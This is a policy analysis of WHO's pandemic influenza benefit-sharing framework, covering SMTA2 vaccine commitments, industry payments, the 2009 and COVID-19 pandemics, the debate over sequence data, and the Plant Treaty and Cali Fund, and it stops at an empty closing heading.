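The framework gives some preference to countries with confirmed cases. Experts are to set priorities among developing countries, "particularly affected countries", and above all those that cannot make or buy vaccine themselves. An affected country would probably qualify whether or not it had sent viruses, since the text does not tie a country's share of the vaccine to its record of sharing. Companies must promise benefits to get the virus, but governments gain collectively. If enough of them share, WHO has something to offer companies, and all governments may benefit. This protects people whose governments do not share, but it also weakens each government's incentive to do so.

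The laboratories that examine a virus must report their results to the country that sent it. They must also supply candidate vaccine strains on request, and that country must receive them at the same time as manufacturers do. A country with its own vaccine factory could start work on a vaccine immediately, but the strain alone is of little use to most countries.

### The SMTA2 menu

Companies choose their commitments from a menu, according to what they make. A manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs must pick at least two of six options:

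1. Donate at least 10% of its real-time pandemic vaccine production to WHO.
2. Reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices.
3. Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment.
4. Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
5. License its technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms, with affordable royalties.
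6. Grant royalty-free licences to such manufacturers, or to WHO, which can pass them on.

"Real-time" production means vaccine as it leaves the factory during the pandemic. Without this term, a company could serve its paying customers first and give WHO whatever remained. A footnote allows WHO to negotiate the 10% figures within a range of 5% to 20%. A vaccine maker could also choose the two licensing options and promise no doses. The licences might eventually do more for developing countries than a donation, but only for those with factories able to use them.

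Manufacturers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one of several options. They can grant either kind of licence, donate test kits, reserve kits at affordable prices, or help developing countries to strengthen their flu laboratories or acquire the technology they need. Universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing, for example by training laboratory staff. Under the contract, manufacturers should consider the same contributions in addition to their main commitments.

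Everyone who signs must handle the virus safely and credit the WHO laboratories that supplied it. Nobody may pass the material to a third party without its own WHO contract. This restriction was one of the points still unresolved in May 2009. The Assembly tightened the rules further in 2019, and the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* now also requires some organisations that use the materials only indirectly to sign.

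Outside the contracts, the promises on vaccines are much weaker. The framework sets an initial target of 150 million doses for a WHO stockpile of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million to help contain the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic begins. But it relies on governments to "urge" manufacturers to donate these doses and to sell vaccine more cheaply to poorer countries, and it says only that companies "may" license their technology. SMTA2 makes some of these measures binding on those who sign it.

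### What companies and universities have signed

The model contract leaves much blank, including the rules on liability, termination and governing law. In the contracts part of *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2026), Adam Strobeyko examines how the parties have filled these gaps. He finds that the core legal terms are stable but that negotiated terms vary considerably, with some of the variation in confidential "term sheets".

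The clearest differences from the model concern benefits. Many vaccine makers have agreed to a package of 10%, donating 8% and reserving 2% at affordable prices. A reader of the model might have expected 20%, with 10% donated and 10% reserved. Strobeyko considers the smaller package a departure from the headline terms but arguably consistent with their flexibility. The 2% reservation is below the permitted minimum of 5%. However, a company that made both commitments at 5% would also commit 10% in total, and would donate only 5% rather than 8%.

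Other manufacturers have promised fixed quantities. One contract commits the manufacturer to reserve 250,000 diagnostic kits, and another to donate 25 million syringes. Some agreements with universities, like the model agreement, require them only to "consider contributing" to a list of measures.

The legal terms vary too. The contract with Denka Seiken, a Japanese manufacturer, sends disputes to arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, while other contracts begin with conciliation. Signed agreements generally allow companies to seek patents on the products they develop, so the patent restriction on the network's laboratories does not extend to industry. Some contracts also contain broad force majeure clauses, which can excuse a company from its obligations.

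WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed SMTA2s. Together they secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antiviral treatment and, as of December 2025, 250,000 diagnostic kits. Since the common package is 10%, some vaccine makers must have promised more.

Most of the contracts promise no vaccine. An undated WHO page, WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, breaks down a slightly earlier total of 93:

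| Who signed | Contracts | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines and antivirals | 15 | Mainly shares of production or treatment courses |
| Makers of other products | 2 | Diagnostic kits and syringes |
| Universities and research institutions | 76 | 29 offered a contribution, mostly training |

The vaccine supply thus depends on no more than 15 contracts, five of them with multinational companies. The largest vaccine maker in the developing world has also signed one. WHO and the manufacturers review their agreements at least every four years to check that business changes have not made any commitments unworkable.

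At the National Academies workshop, Anne Huvos, who runs the framework's secretariat at WHO, estimated that the contracts then in force would yield about 400 million doses. That would have been enough to give one dose to about 5% of the world's people, or two doses to half as many. This is a meaningful supply for health workers and others at high risk in countries that would otherwise have none, but it is far from an equal share of the world's vaccine.

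### A worked example: 100 million doses

Suppose a company with the usual 8% and 2% terms makes 100 million doses during a pandemic. It gives WHO 8 million of them free and sets aside another 2 million for WHO to buy at an affordable price. It can sell the remaining 90 million. If people need two doses each, WHO can vaccinate 5 million people with its 10 million doses.

WHO should receive its doses as they are produced. If the factory releases 5 million doses a week for 20 weeks, WHO should receive 400,000 free doses each week, with the option of buying 100,000 more, starting with the first batch. If production doubles, so do these quantities. If the factory produces no doses, WHO receives none, because the company has promised 10% of its output with no minimum quantity.

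The split between donated and reserved doses affects the cost. Assume, purely for illustration, that other buyers would pay $10 a dose for the whole output and that the affordable price is $4. The table compares the usual terms with the two packages that the model suggests:

| Donated + reserved | Free doses | Doses at $4 | Doses left to sell | Income the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% + 2% (usual contract) | 8 million | 2 million | 90 million | $92 million |
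| 5% + 5% (lowest in range) | 5 million | 5 million | 90 million | $80 million |
| 10% + 10% (headline terms) | 10 million | 10 million | 80 million | $160 million |

At these prices, the usual contract costs the company about 9% of its potential income of $1 billion. WHO does slightly better than it would with two commitments at the bottom of the range, and much worse than under the headline terms. But it would need only $8 million for the reserved doses, compared with $40 million under the headline terms, at a time when every health agency would be short of money.

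### Letting viruses move before the contract is signed

A strict rule against sending viruses to anyone without an SMTA2 can cause delays, because contracts take time to negotiate and a laboratory or vaccine maker may need a new strain immediately. Strobeyko reports that the rule hindered timely virus sharing, with consequences for public health.

WHO and its partners responded with an interim measure called a shipment notice. When the network's laboratory sends a virus, it includes a notice that anyone who uses the virus must sign an SMTA2 with WHO. The recipient can begin work while negotiating the agreement, but must cancel its request if it does not accept the obligation.

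The notice prioritizes speed over bargaining power. Before shipment, WHO can make signing a contract a condition of receiving the virus. Afterwards, the company already has the virus and can take longer to negotiate the percentages. WHO then faces a milder form of the problem that countries face when they send samples abroad and wait for vaccine in return. It still has some leverage, since a flu company will need further strains and WHO can see in the tracking database who received the last one. Signing agreements in advance avoids this problem, so the contracts with large vaccine makers matter more than the notice.

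### The Partnership Contribution

Manufacturers would supply the pandemic vaccine promised under SMTA2 only in a future pandemic. The framework's other main benefit is the Partnership Contribution, a yearly payment that manufacturers of flu vaccines, diagnostics and medicines make to WHO if they use the laboratory network.

Governments set the total at half the network's running costs, which at first came to roughly $28 million a year. The framework allows the total to change with those costs, and it rose to $33.7 million a year from 2025. If the total is still half the running costs, the network now costs about $67 million a year to run.

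The framework left the director-general, an advisory group of 18 experts and the industry to work out how companies would divide the payments, and called for the division to be based on "transparency and equity" and on each company's "nature and capacities". Payments were due to begin in 2012. In October of that year companies still had not paid, although countries were sharing viruses, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012). The parties eventually agreed to base each company's share on its sales of seasonal flu products. If shares were strictly proportional, a company with a tenth of those sales would now pay about $3.4 million a year.

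WHO finds the companies through an annual survey, which it sends to existing contributors, other organisations that do flu research and development, and everyone in the tracking database who has received PIP materials (WHO, *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*). WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) counts any use of the network in the past 15 years. "Use" includes receiving viruses or reagents, having a strain tested, and using information such as sequence data or reports from the meetings that choose vaccine strains.

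The payment therefore also applies to companies that SMTA2 does not cover. A firm that makes only seasonal vaccine never needs a virus with pandemic potential, so it has no reason to sign a contract about pandemic doses. But it relies on the network for advice on which strains to use in its vaccine, and it pays for that. These payments partly correct the lopsided funding of the network before 2011.

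Companies have paid reliably since the slow start. Suerie Moon, who wrote the finance section of the collection by Morich and colleagues, reports that WHO has received $355 million since 2012, or 97% of what it expected. That rate is striking because a resolution of governments cannot by itself oblige a private company to pay. One likely reason is that the sums are small. Moon cites an estimate of $9 billion for the world market in seasonal flu vaccine in 2025, and $33.7 million is less than 0.4% of that. The money helps maintain a network that the companies could not easily replace.

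### What the money buys

Most of the money helps countries with weak flu surveillance and planning prepare for a pandemic. Smaller portions pay for the framework's secretariat and a reserve for the next flu pandemic. Until 2017, the reserve was to receive 30% of all contributions, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*. WHO's current plan, for 2024 to 2030, divides the preparedness work into four areas: national policies and plans, surveillance, community protection, and access to vaccines and other products (WHO's *Influenza* (2024)).

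In practice this means a lot of training and planning. In April and May 2025, contribution funds helped Bhutan run flu pandemic exercises at five hospitals for more than 140 health workers and others. North Korea received support for pandemic planning the same year, according to WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026). The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the programme with helping his agency reach an international standard for overseeing vaccines and medicines. Quick approval matters in a pandemic because donated vaccines can't be used until the regulator approves them.

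WHO has supported 86 countries in this way. Even if the entire $355 million had been split equally among them, each would have received only about $4 million over more than a decade. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, acknowledges that the funds are limited and supplement other sources. The money can pay for a course, a laboratory adviser or a simulation, but not for a vaccine factory.

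These benefits are modest, but they arrive every year. A government deciding whether to send a virus can point to training its own laboratory has received, which is easier to trust than a company's promise of doses in an emergency. The payments also help the companies and their customers, because a better-equipped laboratory in a poor country may detect a dangerous strain sooner. They do not address Indonesia's central complaint, because a country can have an excellent flu laboratory and still wait months for vaccine.

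### Why the seasonal flu market matters

Flu is unusual among diseases that could cause a pandemic because companies sell products against it every year. Seasonal sales give WHO a basis for dividing the contribution and give companies the income to pay it. They also sustain factories that could switch to making pandemic vaccine. The epidemiologist Arnold Monto told the National Academies workshop that the world could not make pandemic flu vaccine without an existing system for making seasonal vaccine.

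The yearly cycle also keeps the companies dependent on the network. A vaccine maker that quarrelled with WHO would need WHO's advice on strains again within months. Huvos thought some parts of the model would be hard to copy because she saw flu as a "unique microcosm of mutually supporting interests", in which governments want vaccine, good vaccine requires shared viruses, and companies want revenue.

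Moon argues that a levy on the sales of firms developing products against dangerous pathogens other than influenza would raise very little before an emergency. Many of these pathogens cause only occasional outbreaks, and scientists have yet to discover some that might cause the next pandemic. Companies may earn something from government stockpiles between outbreaks, but probably nothing close to what they earn from seasonal flu. Most of the firms are small or medium-sized and depend on public money, and many have little or no sales income. Much of what the levy did raise would be public money that governments had given them.

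## Whether promised benefits would arrive in a pandemic

Companies have reliably paid their yearly contributions to WHO, but none has had to supply pandemic vaccine, because no flu pandemic has begun since governments adopted the PIP Framework in 2011. Anyone judging whether companies would deliver the vaccine has to rely on the wording of their contracts with WHO and on what happened in two pandemics that no such contracts covered, the 2009 swine flu and COVID-19.

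### Viruses first, vaccine later

*Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, which covers the lessons of the 2009 pandemic, reports that WHO's collaborating centres received the new virus and within days passed it to the laboratories that build vaccine strains. Producing vaccine takes six months or more, and the first batches would protect only a small part of the world's population.

The shortage would then last for many months. In 2006 WHO set a goal for manufacturers to be able to make two doses for 70% of the world's people within six months of receiving the vaccine strain. By 2016 they could make an estimated 6.37 billion doses a year, up from 1.5 billion, according to *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019*. Meeting the goal would then have required roughly 10 billion doses, which would have taken about a year and a half to make even with every factory at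 full capacity.

During that time, every dose that goes to WHO is one that another buyer does not get, and some of those buyers also have contracts. The UK Health Security Agency's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023), which the British government signed with Seqirus that August, commits the company to make and supply vaccine in a flu pandemic. Seqirus belongs to CSL, the company whose planned vaccine led Indonesia to stop sharing samples. A manufacturer can honour both such a contract and a promise to WHO if it produces enough vaccine. If it doesn't, the government may be able to stop the vaccine from leaving the country, whereas WHO can only take the company to arbitration. An award a year or two later would come too late for people who needed vaccine in the first wave.

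By then, the country that supplied the original virus has little left to bargain with. It can refuse to send later samples, but it would lose foreign analysis of its own epidemic when it badly needs it.

### What the contracts secure

In *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* (2019), the legal scholar Michelle Rourke analysed the framework, its two model contracts and the literature on them to assess whether the arrangement would work as a system of access and benefit-sharing in a flu pandemic. She found that the contracts secure access to viruses better than they secure benefits. Neither contract binds a company to the country that supplied the virus, and she concluded that SMTA2 might fail to produce tangible benefits for supplying countries.

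A country has no claim against a company for doses, because WHO holds that claim instead. This would matter less if WHO could be sure of getting the doses. The more serious weakness is that a company may have a valid excuse for not delivering them.

A vaccine maker may be excused from its promised deliveries by force majeure, a standard contract term that releases a party from liability when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. WHO's model contract, the *SMTA 2*, leaves WHO and each company to agree on the wording. Early contracts with vaccine makers define force majeure to include embargoes, requisition and other acts of government. If the country where a company makes its vaccines bans their export, the company can therefore miss its deliveries to WHO without breaking the contract.

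Companies have good reason to insist on this clause, since they cannot ship vaccines abroad if their own government bans exports. Some would probably refuse to sign without it. But an export ban is also one of the most likely reasons a company would fail to deliver, so the contract gives WHO no remedy in a situation where it may most need one.

WHO staff acknowledge this problem in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026). The paper argues that the framework is a model for fair distribution but concedes that its contracts are subject to national customs and export rules. If governments hoarded vaccine as they did during COVID-19, WHO would have limited access to the promised doses. The concession is somewhat more credible because Huvos runs the framework's secretariat. WHO's director-general has sought periodic assurances from governments that they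 would let companies deliver, but a government could give one sincerely and still break it once its own hospitals were full.

Contracts show what a company could do without breaking them, which may differ from what it would do. A vaccine maker that depends on the flu network every year might deliver even if it had a legal excuse not to. Even a contract with no escape clause would not stop a government from seizing the vaccine. Outsiders also cannot read the confidential term sheets. At a London seminar in July 2023, Rourke said that the framework had helped to build trust, but that it was unclear how long that trust would last in an emergency (Eccleston-Turner and Switzer (2023), in *Pathogens and Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*).

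The promised quantities have become substantial. By July 2026 WHO had contracts with 17 vaccine makers, which Rawlings and colleagues estimate would produce 87% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine. In their best case, WHO's 11% share would come to about 940 million doses in the first 12 months, enough to give two doses to about 6% of the world's people. If factories produced at a steady rate, WHO would receive about 78 million doses a month.

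### Swine flu in 2009

During the 2009 pandemic, WHO distributed a total of 78 million vaccine doses to developing countries that could not buy vaccine on the market. That was roughly one dose for every 87 people in the world, which then had a population of about 6.8 billion.

WHO had no claim on vaccine production in 2009 and had to ask governments and companies for donations. These generally came after paying customers had received their orders, or once governments found they had more vaccine than they needed. Several governments with access to factories put their own people first, even ahead of close allies. Australia told CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. The United States had promised to donate vaccine, but after production problems it said that Americans at high risk would come first. Fidler describes these decisions and adds that Canada gave its contract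 to a Canadian company because it feared that other governments would restrict exports.

Vaccine shortage was only one cause of delay. Halabi's *Obstacles to pH1N1 Vaccine Availability* points to the complicated contracts among manufacturers, WHO, donor governments and recipients. Countries receiving vaccine also had to license it, transport it and persuade people to take it. WHO can settle some of this paperwork before a pandemic, and is trying to do so through the framework's contracts and training programmes.

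The 2009 virus was milder than many governments had feared, which left some of them with spare vaccine. In a deadlier pandemic, they would have less to donate and more reason to stop exports.

### COVID-19

Twelve months after COVID-19 vaccines became available, high-income countries had fully vaccinated 70% of their people and low-income countries 4%, according to Rawlings and colleagues.

WHO and its partners had tried to prevent this by setting up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world and distribute them fairly. They hoped that rich countries would buy through it, which would have given it great bargaining power, but most of those countries made their own deals instead. By March 2021, developed countries, with about 16% of the world's population, had ordered about 70% of that year's expected supply. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population five times over. COVAX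 had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021), in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines*, note that rich governments also offered manufacturers very favourable terms on price and legal liability in return for priority.

Governments restricted supply in more than one way. Bown (2023) examines the American government's use of priority-rated contracts, which require suppliers to fill its orders ahead of others. Vaccine makers depend on ingredients and equipment from several countries, so such measures can delay production abroad even when no government bans the export of finished vaccine. Nor does a factory in a developing country guarantee vaccine for other developing countries. In the spring of 2021, as infections surged at home, India held back exports from the Serum Institute, which was to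 have been COVAX's main early supplier.

Vaccine hoarding may also have harmed the countries that hoarded. In one modelling exercise that Rawlings and colleagues cite, equal sharing reduced infections in the first six months by 25.9% in low-income countries and 15% in high-income ones. Even if that estimate is right, a government that shared its vaccine alone would have suffered the political damage immediately and received only a small part of the benefit.

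Countries could also suffer for reporting what they found. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa alerted the world to a new coronavirus variant, which WHO named Omicron. Within days the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already present elsewhere. The restrictions hurt the region's economies while most of its people were still unvaccinated, which gives health ministries a reason to hesitate before reporting the next variant.

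Neither pandemic tested the exchange of viruses for vaccines, because the framework did not exist in 2009 and does not cover coronaviruses. Rawlings and colleagues argue that vaccines would have been distributed more fairly if the 2020 pandemic had been flu, because WHO would already have had its contracts with manufacturers. This is plausible for purchasing, since COVAX had to find money and then wait behind richer customers, whereas a claim on every batch would have given WHO vaccine from the start. But both pandemics showed that governments with vaccine factories in their countries will keep vaccine at home, and WHO has no contracts with those governments.

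### The case against trading viruses for vaccines

Some critics, including Eccleston-Turner and Rourke, conclude that better contracts would not solve the problem because it was a mistake to link viruses to vaccines. They argue that governments and companies share an interest in ending a pandemic, but a trade turns them into sellers who want as many benefits as possible and buyers who want to give as few as possible, at a time when delay means more deaths.

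They also think the incentives cannot work under WHO, which has to distribute vaccine by need and so cannot reward countries for sending viruses. A poor country can therefore hope to receive doses without sharing, while a rich country knows it will probably never be among the neediest, so the prospect of doses gives it no reason to share.

Third, samples of a virus lose their bargaining value as it spreads. In 2015 Brazil reported that Zika, long thought mild, was associated with serious birth defects, and foreign researchers wanted new samples. It was unclear what the country's laws on genetic resources allowed laboratories to export, and Brazil's lawyers began negotiating terms with the United States. Then Zika reached Puerto Rico, a US territory where the CDC could get samples, and the talks ended without Brazil sending any. With COVID-19 there was even less to negotiate, because China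 released the genetic sequence early and the virus soon spread to many countries.

Eccleston-Turner and Rourke also object on moral grounds to exchanging vaccines for viruses. International law recognises a right to health, which in their view includes access to pandemic vaccines. Under such an exchange, countries with no valuable virus to offer seem to have a weaker claim to vaccines. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke would rather treat virus sharing and vaccine access as separate public goods. One proposal along these lines is a permanent successor to COVAX, securely funded by levies on the drug industry, that would buy vaccines in advance for poorer countries whether or not they had shared viruses.

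Poorer countries have already tried relying on goodwill. In the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody made vaccine supply a condition of sharing virus samples, and after a year low-income countries had vaccinated 4% of their people. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, foreign laboratories took many samples out of the region without any agreement with its governments, and those countries have since found it hard to assert their rights. Before Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples, WHO had no claim on any company's pandemic vaccine, but it now has claims on about a tenth of the expected supply.

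Eccleston-Turner and Rourke accept much of this. They describe viruses as one of developing countries' few sources of leverage, and say it would be unjust to expect these countries to give that up without binding commitments on vaccines. They think rich countries should move first by creating a fair distribution system.

The critics are right that a trade cannot produce a fair distribution by itself, since WHO's share would cover only a small fraction of the people who need vaccine. But poorer countries would not necessarily do better without one. The proposed successor to COVAX would need money from rich governments every year, and export bans in the countries that make vaccine would stop its shipments just as they would stop WHO's. The right to health has helped campaigners widen access to HIV medicines, which companies can make in large quantities year after year, but it would not relieve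 the shortage of doses in the first months of a pandemic.

### When sharing is worth it for a country

A simple formula helps to show how much a government has to trust the promise before sharing makes sense. Suppose that it shares a virus if

pB + S ≥ C + O

B is the value of the promised benefits, and p is the chance that they arrive. S is the safety the country itself gains from sharing, for example through a foreign laboratory's analysis of its outbreak. C is what the country loses by sharing, including through any travel bans that follow. O is the outside option, such as a private deal with a company.

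Suppose, with invented numbers, that B = 100, S = 10, C = 20 and O = 30. The country shares if 100p + 10 is at least 50, so p must be at least 0.4. It will share even if it thinks delivery is somewhat less likely than not, but it will refuse if it thinks the chance is only one in three.

The events described above change these numbers. If the government expects travel bans like those after Omicron, C might rise to 50, and p would have to be at least 0.7. If C rose above 80, the country would not share even if delivery were guaranteed. When a virus spreads abroad, as Zika did, the outside option, O, shrinks. If O fell to zero, the country would share even if it thought the promise had only a one in ten chance of being kept, and it would be in a poor position to demand a better one.

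The formula assumes that a country that keeps its virus loses the promised benefits. Under the PIP Framework it may not, because WHO distributes vaccine by need. If the country would receive the same doses either way, pB cancels out. Sharing then brings a gain of 10 against costs of 50, and more reliable delivery does not change the decision. Most countries do send flu viruses to the network, so they presumably see a larger safety gain or lower costs than in this example, or care about their reputation.

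### Making the promise more reliable

The table below uses the same numbers to compare possible remedies. The government initially believes the chance of delivery is only 0.3, and it receives the benefits only if it shares. The changes are also invented.

| Remedy | pB + S | C + O | Does the country share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 10 = 40 | 50 | No |
| A fifth of the benefits paid up front | 20 + 24 + 10 = 54 | 50 | Yes |
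| Stockpile held abroad: vaccine half as useful, p = 0.9 | 45 + 10 = 55 | 50 | Yes |
| Local factory: p = 0.7, outside option doubles | 70 + 10 = 80 | 80 | Only just |
| Threat to suspend access raises p to 0.45 | 45 + 10 = 55 | 50 | Yes |

Up-front payment helps because the country does not have to trust anyone to deliver that part of the deal. The payer instead bears the risk that a government will take the money and withhold the virus samples. Yearly payments limit this risk, and the Partnership Contribution is already paid yearly. The contribution may also make later deliveries more useful. Rawlings and colleagues report that of 48 countries whose drug regulators received support under the framework, 47 licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Eight that had received no vaccine in 2009 were able to license one within 15 days of WHO's emergency listing. The paper does not compare the 48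 countries with countries that had no support, so the programme's effect is uncertain.

A stockpile can escape export bans only if it is stored outside the vaccine-producing countries before the pandemic begins. A flu vaccine stockpiled that early has to be made before anyone knows the pandemic strain, so it may match the virus poorly. It also expires and needs replacing. A stockpile could still protect health workers while factories switched to the right strain. However, most of what WHO has secured is a claim on future production, which an export ban can block.

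Local production gives a country control over its own supply. According to *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019*, capacity in low- and middle-income countries grew in the decade after 2006, partly through a WHO project to transfer technology. The framework's contracts have contributed less, since none of the first nine vaccine makers to sign chose the licensing options. As the table suggests, a local factory can also weaken the incentive to share, because a country that can make vaccine from its own virus depends less on others. Indonesia's talks with Baxter similarly meant that it had less to lose by refusing to share.

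Suspending access would mean giving no more viruses to those who failed to deliver. This could deter a company, because it needs new strains for its seasonal vaccine every year. It would be much harder to use against a government that had banned exports. If other countries stopped sending samples to the collaborating centres in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, they would damage their own early warning system. If they cut off manufacturers during a pandemic, there would be less vaccine for everyone.

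Bown proposes that, as part of a pandemic treaty, willing countries sign an agreement that includes enforceable limits on export restrictions. The agreement would bind governments, which WHO's contracts with companies do not do. But trade disputes take years to resolve, and a government facing a deadly pandemic might keep the vaccine and accept the penalty later.

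## Ways around the bargain: sequence data, voluntary payment and bilateral deals

Flu vaccine makers sign contracts with WHO because they need viruses that its laboratories hold. A company that can legally get what it needs elsewhere has no such reason to promise anything. It may be able to work from a virus's genetic sequence, or get samples from a government that has made its own deal with the source country. Where payment under a benefit-sharing scheme is voluntary, a company may also legally use the resource without paying.

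### How a vaccine can start from a file

A laboratory sequences a virus by reading the order of the chemical letters in the virus's genetic material and storing them as text. A flu virus has about 13,500 letters, so the file is small enough to email. A vaccine maker mainly needs the part that codes for a surface protein, and it can order a synthetic copy of that gene from a DNA manufacturer.

For an mRNA vaccine, the company uses the synthetic gene to make messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions to cells, and encloses it in tiny droplets of fat. After the injection, the recipient's cells produce the viral protein. Companies that grow vaccine in eggs can also use synthetic genes by combining them with the six genes from the 1934 Puerto Rico strain.

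Developing a vaccine from a published genetic sequence can be fast. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's sequence in January 2020, the American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in mid-March. In 2013, Novartis and its partners had similarly begun building a vaccine strain for H7N9 bird flu from sequences that Chinese scientists had posted online.

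Scientists still need samples of live virus to check whether the antibodies a vaccine produces stop the virus, and to run tests in ferrets. But a company can do the first and most urgent part of the work without a sample, and by the time it needs one, the outbreak may have spread to a country that supplies samples freely.

### Why the flu contracts miss it

An SMTA2 applies when someone outside the flu network receives "PIP biological materials", which are physical. If a company downloads a sequence, no laboratory ships anything, so WHO has no delivery to make conditional on a contract.

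For pandemic flu, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the 17 vaccine makers that have signed account for most of the expected production. The vaccine options in the model contract are also set as a share of a company's pandemic output, however it designed the vaccine. WHO counts the use of sequence data, too, when it decides which companies owe the yearly Partnership Contribution. The gap matters more for a new company that works only from sequences and never needs a sample. It would matter even more for a disease that lacks flu's network and yearly market, and for which WHO has no existing contracts.

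### Open and registered databases

In 2006, Indonesia put its H5N1 sequences in GenBank, a database run by the United States government. Anyone can download a sequence from it without giving a name or accepting conditions, so publishing there gave Indonesia no claim on any vaccine.

GISAID, the database to which Indonesia promised its sequences in 2008, requires users to register and identify themselves. They must also agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not to share it with unregistered people. These rules address Indonesia's complaint about scientific credit, but they do not oblige vaccine makers to supply any vaccine. *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, concludes that no single database has terms that ensure fair access to the resulting products.

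Registration does make it possible to add such terms, since database operators could ask users to accept a contract before giving them access. One of the main disputes over the Pandemic Agreement's annex is how far databases should go in imposing these terms.

### Speed against conditions

Drug companies and rich countries usually make the case for open data, but Love (2026), who works for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines, also makes it in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*. He wants manufacturers to have binding duties to share vaccine, but he thinks attaching those duties to the data is a mistake.

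One of his reasons is that researchers learn most from a sequence by combining it with other information, such as protein structures, patient records, animal experiments and wastewater samples. If each sequence comes with its own permitted uses and a record of everyone who has handled it, scientists cannot easily merge it into a shared collection. Requiring them to ask before passing data on can stop a useful collaboration.

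His other main reason is that tracing becomes impractical once companies use AI. A model that helps design vaccines may be trained on millions of viral sequences, and training blends information from all of them, so nobody can normally show that one country's sequence was responsible for a new vaccine. A payment rule that depends on proving use would therefore be hard to enforce against the companies with the most advanced methods.

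Supporters of conditions argue that without them, poorer countries give up control of the sequence while companies keep control of the product. A government cannot take back a file that others have copied, so it must set any terms before it publishes. Companies, meanwhile, patent the vaccines they develop and can charge what rich customers will pay. A health ministry that waited a year for COVID-19 vaccine may see an appeal to the value of sharing as selective.

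Both sides are partly right, and some conditions are much less burdensome than others. Registering and accepting standard terms might take a scientist a few minutes, which would barely slow the response to an outbreak. Negotiating permission for each use could take months. Tracking every use would also take a lot of work and, if Love is right, would often fail. But the lighter conditions do the least to secure vaccines, because a registered user can still leak a sequence and a laboratory in another country can publish a nearly identical one.

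### What users paid for seeds

Governments have also tried giving users broad access to a resource and asking for money later. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, known as the Plant Treaty, gives plant breeders access to a shared pool of crop seeds on standard terms. Some of what breeders earn from new varieties is supposed to go into the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports farmers and conservation in developing countries.

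Morich and colleagues report that the fund raised $36.9 million between its launch in 2009 and the middle of 2025. Most of it came from voluntary donations by European governments. Plant breeders worldwide paid only $0.8 million for using the shared seeds, which is about 2% of the total, or $50,000 a year. The flu network's manufacturers now owe almost as much every year as the seed fund raised in total over 16 years.

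The treaty does make some payments compulsory. A company owes a share of its sales if it sells a variety bred from the shared seeds and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding. If it leaves the variety open to other breeders, payment is voluntary. Breeding a new crop variety often takes a decade, and companies can avoid the obligation by using seeds from their own collections. Governments met in November 2025 to agree on ways to raise more money, but they did not reach an agreement.

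### The Cali Fund

The Convention on Biological Diversity has a newer fund specifically for sequence data, the Cali Fund. The convention's members created it at a 2024 meeting in Colombia, and it opened in February 2025. It invites companies that profit from genetic data on plants, animals, fungi, viruses and other microbes to contribute 1% of their yearly profits or 0.1% of their yearly revenue. The main targets are drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies.

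The two rates produce the same payment for a company whose profit is 10% of its revenue. Companies with higher profit margins would pay less under the revenue rate. A drug company with sales of $50 billion and profits of $10 billion would pay $50 million on its revenue or $100 million on its profits.

The fund's designers suggested it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085 in total, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI had given $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. At the revenue rate, a single company with annual sales of about $7 million would owe about as much for one year as the fund had collected in total.

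The simplest explanation is that companies can get the data without paying. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told the news agency AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. National laws could solve this by making all of them pay, but Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage payment.

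Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they want governments to recognise the fund's certificates of payment so that they do not have to pay again under national laws. The drug industry's international federation says the fund duplicates existing law and misunderstands how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

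Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity discussed the fund again in Armenia in October 2026. A draft decision from the meeting's president, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps both rates indicative and leaves the harder questions to a working group. It would let the fund start paying out early if the fund reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected. To encourage payment, the draft also proposes yearly certificates for companies that pay.

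Landry cautions that the small sum does not yet prove the fund has failed, which is fair for a scheme less than two years old. But the flu payments suggest that time alone will not fix the fund. Flu companies pay WHO reliably although nothing legally compels them to, and they need its network every year. A company that pays nothing into the Cali Fund can still download the same data.

### American health deals

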